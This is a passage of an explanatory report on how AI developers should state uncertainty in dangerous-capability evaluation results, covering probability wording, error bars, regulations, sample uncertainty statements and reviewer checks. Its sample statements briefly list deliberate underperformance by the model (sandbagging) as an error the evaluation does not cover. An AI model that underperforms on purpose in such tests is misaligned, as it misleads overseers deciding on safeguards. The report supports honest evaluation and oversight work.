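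Organizations could also define probability terms to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built scales from the meanings people already gave the terms. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones used by the IPCC and by US and British intelligence. For climate, Budescu reports that ranges based on Americans' answers matched about 40% of the estimates from Australian and British readers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

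A scale of probability terms based on ordinary usage would be more useful for conveying a 35% chance than a remote one. People's average interpretations of extreme terms tend to be closer to 50% than the official definitions are, so such a scale leaves little room to distinguish 1% from 0.01%. A developer writing about catastrophic risks would still need to give numbers.

### "Unlikely" and "a small chance"

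Two phrases can suggest the same probability and still lead to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would work as when they read that this was "quite uncertain". A separate group had assigned the two phrases the same probability. The first phrase draws attention to reasons the treatment might work, and the second to reasons it might not.

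The official scales use mostly negative terms for low probabilities, such as "unlikely" and "improbable". In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared these with positive terms in eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one described as having "a small probability". In earlier experiments, however, people found the negative terms more useful for making a decision, even though they trusted the positive terms more.

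Suppose a developer reports that "the model is unlikely to be above the threshold." This wording prompts readers to think about why the model might be safe, whereas "there is some chance that the model is above the threshold" prompts them to think about why it might not be. A developer that wants to release the model therefore has an incentive to choose the first wording, and a campaigner who opposes the release has an incentive to choose the second.

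The developer might not notice this effect if it only asked test readers what probability they had understood, because in the medical experiment the wording changed people's decisions without changing the probability they understood. Giving both probabilities, 35% above the threshold and 65% below, seems a sensible precaution, though none of these experiments tested it.

### Mixing up likelihood and confidence

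Juanchich and colleagues' result also matters for reports that rate likelihood and confidence in the evidence separately. Their participants used a likelihood term to judge how much scientists agreed, which is part of what the IPCC's confidence scale is meant to convey. Kause and colleagues found the reverse influence when they surveyed IPCC authors, who gave "likely" a wider range of probabilities when "medium confidence" appeared next to it. If people who write with the two scales let one affect the other, readers who have never seen the guidance probably will too.

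There is less direct evidence about government officials. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on the IPCC's use of these terms, describes a dispute at a 2021 meeting where governments approved a climate report line by line. Saudi Arabia's delegate argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". But the 50% referred to the share of a change that one cause was responsible for, while "very likely" referred to the probability that the statement was true. The chapter describes the delegation's repeated questions about wording as a way of slowing the meeting, so the delegate may have understood the difference.

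An evaluation report could easily cause the same confusion by accident. The invented developer's model solved 62% of its tasks, the threshold is 70%, and there is a 35% chance that the model is above it. Someone skimming a summary with all three percentages could mistake 35% for the score. The developer can reduce this risk by writing the score and threshold as 0.62 and 0.70 and using percentages only for probabilities.

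Readers also need to know which claim a confidence rating applies to. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) quotes an IPCC sentence which says that the level of warming that would trigger climate tipping points is uncertain, and that the risk of crossing them rises with temperature. The sentence ends with "(medium confidence)", and it's hard to tell whether this covers both claims or only the second. ICD 203's rule of keeping likelihood and confidence in separate sentences would help, as long as the confidence sentence specifies the claim.

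### Do numbers make people overconfident?

Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers because they feared that an exact-looking probability would make a guess seem scientific and encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, mostly senior US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

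In the first experiment, participants read about proposed operations such as a hostage rescue. Some saw probabilities in words and others saw them as percentages. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for going ahead and their support for waiting for more information.

Seeing numbers either reduced people's support for acting or hardly changed it. Online participants' support fell by an average of 0.45 points when they saw percentages. Among the 199 officials who read only the hostage scenario, support for the rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the 208 officials who read all three scenarios, overall support hardly changed.

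Part of this caution may have come from how the researchers converted words into numbers. In the hostage scenario, they changed the chance of harming civilians from "unlikely" to 35%. Most readers surveyed by Wark and by Wintle and colleagues would have taken "unlikely" to mean a lower probability, so the percentage probably made the rescue look more dangerous. The experiment is still good evidence against the fear that numbers encourage recklessness, but it is weaker evidence that numbers themselves cause caution.

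It is also unclear what caution would mean for a company board. Less support for releasing a model means a delay, but less support for paying for expensive safeguards could mean doing without them until more tests come in. A report can avoid some of this ambiguity by stating which safeguards will apply while testing continues.

The second experiment suggests that report writers may judge probabilities less accurately when they use percentages. Participants judged how likely 35 statements about world affairs were to be true, using either percentages or seven fixed terms. Officials who used percentages had Brier scores about 14% worse than those who used the terms, though the gap shrank to between 6% and 11% under some other ways of converting the terms to probabilities. Those who used percentages chose extreme probabilities more often than their knowledge justified. Most of the gap came from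 the weakest forecasters, and there was no significant difference among the better half.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) later collected 63,130 such judgments from 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time, and they were overconfident whether they used words or numbers. Two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence. The judgments were quick answers to survey questions, and formal analysis can be much better. Friedman cites a study that found 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit to be underconfident.

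For evaluation reports, this suggests giving readers numbers but being careful about where the numbers come from. The invented developer calculated its 35% from an uncertainty budget, which offers some protection against overconfident guesses. Specialists still used their judgment to estimate the elicitation gap in that budget, so they could take the training first.

### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

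In 2020, van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments testing whether readers trust figures less when the source admits uncertainty, as a company might worry about its own report. The experiments had 5,780 participants in total, and one ran on the BBC News website. They varied whether figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming came with a statement of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the statement was in words rather than a numerical range.

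Vague statements of uncertainty may therefore reduce trust more than precise ones. If the result also holds for AI safety reports, a developer would lose less trust by publishing a range for a score than by writing that it reached a conclusion "with some uncertainty", as Anthropic did for its higher biological threshold.

Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019), in *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals may be more likely*, found that people perceive wide predictions as less certain, even though a wider range is more likely to contain the true value. A developer that publishes a range of 0.52 to 0.82 may therefore look less competent than a rival that counts only sampling error and publishes 0.52 to 0.72. The developer can partly counter this by listing the errors its range covers, so that readers can see why the rival's is narrower.

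Most figures in the trust experiments also had no obvious connection to the source's profits. An AI company reporting on its own product has more to gain from a reassuring answer. Readers might trust it more for admitting uncertainty, or suspect it of using uncertainty as an excuse.

### How experts misread error bars

Scientific training doesn't reliably prevent people from misreading graphs. In 2005, Belia and colleagues asked published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a chart until two averages looked only just significantly different at the 5% level. The 473 responses showed that many researchers had serious misconceptions about error bars and did not adequately distinguish 95% confidence intervals from bars showing one standard error.

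If two independent averages have equally wide 95% intervals that just touch, a gap at least that big would arise by chance about 0.6% of the time if there were no true difference. If the bars show one standard error instead, the figure is about 16%. A reader who treats "just touching" as the boundary of significance would be too strict with 95% intervals and too lenient with standard error bars.

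Overlap is an especially poor guide when two models attempt the same tasks. The invented developer's new model has an interval of 0.52 to 0.72, and its previous model has one of 0.40 to 0.60. Because these intervals overlap, many readers would conclude that the improvement might be luck, even though the paired interval excludes zero. The developer should draw the paired interval if it wants to show whether the model improved.

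Confidence intervals are difficult to interpret even without a chart. In 2014, Hoekstra and colleagues showed 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six false statements about a 95% interval, including that the true value had a 95% probability of lying within that particular interval. On average, members of each group endorsed more than three of the statements.

Arawjo considers this distinction largely irrelevant to practical decisions, and for the invented test the Bayesian interval is almost identical to the ordinary one. A worse mistake is to read 0.52 to 0.72 as the range of what the model could do for an attacker, because that interval doesn't account for the prompt, the grader or the elicitation gap. A label such as "sampling error only" might prevent this mistake, though teaching readers the correct definition of a confidence interval wouldn't.

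Readers also tend to treat every value inside an error bar as plausible and every value outside it as ruled out. Arawjo suggests a bar that is solid across the 95% interval and fades out through the 99% and 99.9% intervals, adapting a design that helped readers draw more accurate conclusions in earlier experiments. The fading would discourage readers from treating a capability threshold just outside the 95% interval as safely out of reach.

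The kind of interval shown can also change how large an effect looks. In 2020, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman compared charts showing the uncertainty of an average with charts showing how much individual results varied. People who saw the uncertainty of the average overestimated the benefit of a treatment, were willing to pay more for it, and underestimated how much results varied between individuals.

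In an uplift study with enough participants, the average improvement could have a very narrow uncertainty interval even if a few people gained a great deal and most gained nothing. Those few may be the main danger. A chart of every participant's result, like the one Anthropic published for its expert ratings, would show them.

### Readers of AI evaluation reports

No published experiments seem to have tested how regulators, company boards or journalists read AI evaluation results. Arawjo's article on AI charts applies findings from other fields and does not test readers. The press coverage of Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" shows that misreadings happen, though not how often or which wording would prevent them.

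The findings about ambiguous words probably apply best to AI regulators. The public, intelligence officials and climate scientists have all disagreed about what such words mean, and nothing suggests that regulators would differ. Printing a range also helped with three different scales.

The size of the benefit is harder to predict. Wintle and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers agreed more with the official ranges, so technically trained regulators may start with higher agreement and gain less. Strong opinions could work against this, since interpretations in the climate studies varied with people's ideology and beliefs about climate change, and many readers of AI reports already have firm views about whether AI is dangerous.

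Findings about decisions are the least certain to apply to board members. Participants in these experiments answered alone, about imaginary operations or treatments, and had nothing at stake. Board members can question the people who wrote the report, argue with one another and ask for another test. They may also lose money if they decide to wait. The experiments on likelihood terms rarely asked about probabilities below 5%, while the most serious claims in risk reports are about far smaller probabilities.

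Testing the basic question would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly give officials the same verdict either with or without a number, then ask what probability the developer meant. If the number raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 82%, as it did for Wintle and colleagues' readers, about 60 officials per version would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. AISI or a similar body could probably recruit that many from the people who already receive its reports.

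### Choices the evidence supports

A likelihood term should appear with its probability every time, because about half of readers never open a separate table. If the hypothetical developer prints a range, it should give both ends. Budescu recommends letting authors narrow the standard range when the evidence justifies it, so the developer could print its own estimate instead of ICD 203's 20–45%.

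It is unclear from the evidence whether the number should come before the word. The experiments by Budescu and by Wintle and colleagues put the number after the word, and neither compared the two orders. In the NATO experiment, readers did just as well with no word, so putting the number first probably does no harm, and it lets readers see the probability before a word like "unlikely" can influence them. The invented developer also has a reason to drop the word, because a different assumption about the elicitation gap could change it from "unlikely" to "likely".

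For a threshold decision, the developer should draw the interval that accounts for every source of error in its error budget, 0.52 to 0.82, with a line marking the 0.70 threshold. The label should identify it as a 95% interval and list the errors it covers. A bar of one standard error would look more impressive but mislead many readers, including scientists.

The summary should state the probability, the event it refers to and the safeguards the developer has chosen, because many people will read only the summary. Confidence in the evidence should have its own sentence that names the claim it applies to. Verbs such as "may", "might" and "suggests" are poor substitutes for a probability, because even professional analysts disagreed about what "might" and "suggests" meant and took "may" to mean an even chance.

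## Writing the uncertainty statement and checking it

The hypothetical developer now has to put its estimate, interval and probability into a statement, using wording that readers are likely to understand. The EU and California have binding rules on reporting about advanced models, and several official bodies have published voluntary guidance, but none of these requires an uncertainty budget.

### What the rules require

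The EU's AI Act binds companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe. One way to comply is to follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. Companies can also show compliance by other appropriate means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers, including requesting information and recalling models, were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

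A company that signs the Code takes on the more specific duty of making sure its evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is right for the test itself and doesn't come from a fault such as a broken scoring program. External validity means the result carries over to real-world conditions. Reproducibility means somebody else can repeat the test and get a consistent result. An uncertainty budget would be good evidence on all three, but a developer could also argue that its evaluations meet these requirements without giving the size of any error.

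Signatories must also use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches the abilities of likely attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists fine-tuning among the Code's examples of suitable methods. The invented developer hasn't tried fine-tuning, so if it had signed the Code, it might have to explain why.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The reports summarize the results of risk assessments and outside evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A developer can summarize a result without giving an interval. Under the California Legislature's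 *SB 53*, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can do this confidentially, so the public may never learn how certain those assessments were.

US federal guidance is voluntary. The most relevant document, NIST AI 800-2, is still in its first public draft, which NIST released in January 2026 and announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark measures (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

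The draft also draws on NIST Technical Note 1900, a guide to expressing measurement uncertainty, so it comes closer to an uncertainty budget than the other documents. Its two main sources of variation are the choice of test items and the model's inconsistency between attempts. However, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that the analysis "may not statistically account for factors such as prompt format". An evaluator who followed the draft could therefore report the invented developer's 0.049 for sampling and mention prompts only in a note.

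The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further and recommend that evaluators vary the prompts, data formats and infrastructure and report how much the results change. Drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they also warned against presenting a single run as proof of reliable capability.

Other federal documents are still drafts or are secret. NIST is taking comments until February on the draft it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the US government's current term for AI. Another NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), includes a basic template for models in which the evaluation section is optional, although anyone adapting the template can make it mandatory. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but did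 not disclose the document or its metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the best-practice document that the International Network completed in July. The document advises evaluators to report "standard errors, confidence intervals, or credible intervals", but only as one item in a list of common problems to look for when debugging a test. It does not cover red teaming, uplift studies, expert assessments or the interpretation of results, so a developer could follow all its advice and still not know whether a score of 0.67 is far enough below 0.70.

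### The statement at three lengths

A complete statement gives the measured quantity, the estimate with its interval, the errors that the interval covers, the errors it leaves out, the probability of being above the threshold, the evidence confidence, and a finding that would change the judgment. For the invented test, the developer could fit all of this into a row of a results table:

| Measured quantity | Estimate (95% interval) | Errors covered | Errors left out | Chance of being above 0.70 | Evidence confidence | What would change the judgment |
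|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks like these that a well-resourced attacker could get the model to solve | 0.67 (0.52–0.82); observed score 0.62 | Choice of tasks, prompt and grader; elicitation gap of 0 to 0.10 | Fine-tuning; deliberate underperformance; relevance of the tasks to real attacks | 35% | Low | An average elicitation gap above 0.08 |

In the main text, it has room to describe the attacker and give reasons:

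> We estimate that a well-resourced attacker could get the model to solve 0.67 of all tasks like the 100 in our test, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.82. The model scored 0.62 in our test. We added 0.05 because we assume that an attacker with ten times our computing budget and several months to improve the prompts would score up to 0.10 higher. The interval covers uncertainty from our choice of tasks, prompt and grader, and about the attacker's advantage. It does not cover deliberate underperformance by the model, how well the tasks represent real attacks, or fine-tuning, which we did not try. There is a 35% chance that the true value is above our threshold of 0.70. Other assumptions about the attacker's advantage give chances between 22% and 59%. We have low confidence in the evidence for these probabilities, because we ran one test and no outside group has repeated it. We are monitoring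 use more closely and limiting access to vetted users. If further work showed an average advantage above 0.08, the chance of exceeding the threshold would pass 50% and we would withhold the model.

The executive summary needs a single sentence:

> There is a 35% chance that a well-resourced attacker could get the model to score above our threshold of 0.70 on tasks like those we tested. We have low confidence in the evidence for that figure. We estimate that such an attacker could reach 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.82. The interval covers uncertainty from the tasks, prompt, grader and elicitation, but not from fine-tuning, deliberate underperformance or relevance to real attacks. We would withhold the model if attackers could add more than 0.08 to the score we measured.

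This sentence is too long to read comfortably, and it breaks the US intelligence rule against putting likelihood and confidence in one sentence. The words "for that figure" at least tie the confidence rating to the 35%. If the summary has room for two or three sentences, the developer should split it. An editor who has to shorten it can cut the text in brackets, which readers can find in the table. The probability should stay at the beginning, where people are most likely to read it.

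### Five checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should start with the interval, because it is hard to judge whether a summary is too strong without knowing which errors the evidence covers.

1. Work out what the interval covers. The sign of failure is an interval without an explanation, but a reviewer can often identify one by calculating the sampling interval independently. The Wilson formula reproduces ISED's interval for 83 correct answers out of 100, for example, so that interval covers the choice of questions and leaves out the prompt and grader. A much narrower interval probably covers only repeated attempts at the same tasks, or extends one standard error each way.

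2. Compare every claim in the summary with the passage that supports it. The summary fails if it drops a qualification or turns a result about certain tasks into a claim about the model in general. If the invented developer's summary read "The model is below the threshold", the 35% in the body would contradict it.

3. Remove each caveat in turn and see whether anything else in the report would have to change. A useful caveat affects the estimate, the interval, the confidence rating, the scope of the claim or the safeguards. Without the allowance for elicitation, the invented developer's 35% would fall to 13%. Without the caveat about fine-tuning, its claim would extend to attackers who fine-tune the model. If removing a caveat would change nothing, the developer should estimate its effect or explain why the effect is negligible.

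4. Look for setups missing from the report. One sign is a score with no mention of how many prompts, scaffolds or settings the evaluators tried. Another is a setting that differs from those in the report's other tests for no stated reason. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with the model gpt-oss on 198 science questions, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were small enough to be chance, but a developer that wanted a low score could have published only the 74%.

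5. Check whether the method has changed since the last report. The sign of failure is a trend, or a phrase such as "similar to the previous model", based on scores from different versions of the test. The International Network recommends version numbers like those of software, in which a new first digit means a significant change in design. After such a change, the developer should rerun an older model, as Anthropic did with its virology test. Definitions need the same check, because a company that redefines "very low" can keep its rating while the risk grows.

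Anyone who has the report can check the interval, the summary and the caveats. Setups left out of the report are harder to find because a published score doesn't show them. The Network recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried or discarded, with the reason, and label each log as debugging, development or final. A reviewer with access to the developer's staff should ask for that record.

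### Cost and short schedules

An uncertainty budget takes more resources to produce than a score, and small teams can't measure everything. The Network leaves open which practices these teams should prioritize and whether lower-compute versions of a test count as good practice.

In the invented test, money is best spent on further work on the elicitation gap, because that work could change the decision about safeguards. Running the 100 tasks with three more prompts would reduce the combined uncertainty from 0.075 to about 0.067, and so would writing and running 100 more tasks. If the estimate stayed at 0.67, either step would lower the chance of exceeding the threshold only from 35% to 33%, which would not change the safeguards.

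Time may be scarcer than money. Amironesei and Dunietz note that documentation can delay a release by adding steps, but can also speed one up by making information easier for staff to find. They advise organizations to document continuously rather than at the end.

The invented developer could write most of its statement before the test and add the results afterwards, because it already knows the measured quantity, the threshold, the errors it plans to measure and the decision rule. The Network describes a stricter version of this, called preregistration, in which evaluators document the experiments, draft reports of the results and get both approved before they start setting up the model for testing. The developer could also reuse its estimates of prompt and grader variation from an earlier, similar test, provided it says so. If some tests are still running at release, it should list them,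 give a date for the update and choose its safeguards as if the missing results might be bad.

### Secrecy and the wish for a reassuring result

The tasks might help someone carry out an attack, and so might a description of the technique that raised the model's score most, but nothing in the sample statement would.

ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developers who have to fix the problems. When a set of tasks is too dangerous to publish, evaluators can describe how they created and checked it and perhaps provide synthetic examples. If the invented developer has a government institute check the withheld material, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest, the developer should still mark each omission, because a redaction can hide a weak test as well as a dangerous detail.

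The developer's interest in a reassuring result is harder to deal with. If the developer assumed that attackers had no advantage, it would no longer have to limit access to vetted users, a restriction that probably costs it sales. Few outsiders could prove the assumption wrong.

ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any conflict of interest. Disclosure warns readers but doesn't correct the estimate. Choosing the gap and the decision rule before the test would help more. But the developer might guess from earlier models which gap will give the answer it wants, so people with no stake in the release should set the gap if possible. Employees can also object when a summary is stronger than the evidence. SB 53 extends whistleblower protections, according to Goodwin, and this may make objecting easier.

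A required format could do harm if people treated it as proof of quality. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches to reporting may encourage gaming. A developer could fill in every column of the sample table and still get a low probability by assuming a weak attacker. Reviewers should spend more time examining that assumption than checking that every column is filled in.

### A minimum version and a full version

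A small team that has run one test once can still write an honest statement. For the invented test, it might read:

> The model solved 62 of 100 tasks, with one attempt at each (95% interval 0.52 to 0.71, sampling error only). We used one prompt and one AI grader and did not measure how much other choices would change the score. We did not try to improve the model's performance, so an attacker might do better. This result does not show that the model is below the threshold of 0.70.

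The team should also have people re-mark a random sample of the answers. If they re-mark 50 and find no mistakes, the grader's error rate is probably below 6%. A result that decides whether to release a model needs more work:

| Part of the statement | Minimum version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Sampling error only, with a label | Every error in the uncertainty budget |
| Prompts and graders | One of each, with exact versions and settings | Several of each, with the number tried and the range of scores |
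| Elicitation | A description of what the team tried | An estimated gap for a stated attacker, checked by a second team |
| Probability of being above the threshold | None, with the reason | One figure, plus the results under other assumptions |
| Plan | Threshold and scoring rule written down before the test | Preregistered tests, decision rule and draft report |
| Review | The five checks, by a colleague who did not run the test | The same checks, by an outsider with the logs and the unredacted report |

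The minimum version may be enough when the score is far from the threshold. If the invented model had solved only 20 of the 100 tasks, its interval would run from 0.13 to 0.29, and the errors omitted from the minimum version would have to add more than 0.40 to the upper end to reach the threshold of 0.70. With 62 tasks solved, the interval already contains the threshold, so the team would need the full version to argue for weaker safeguards. It could also skip that work and apply the stronger ones.
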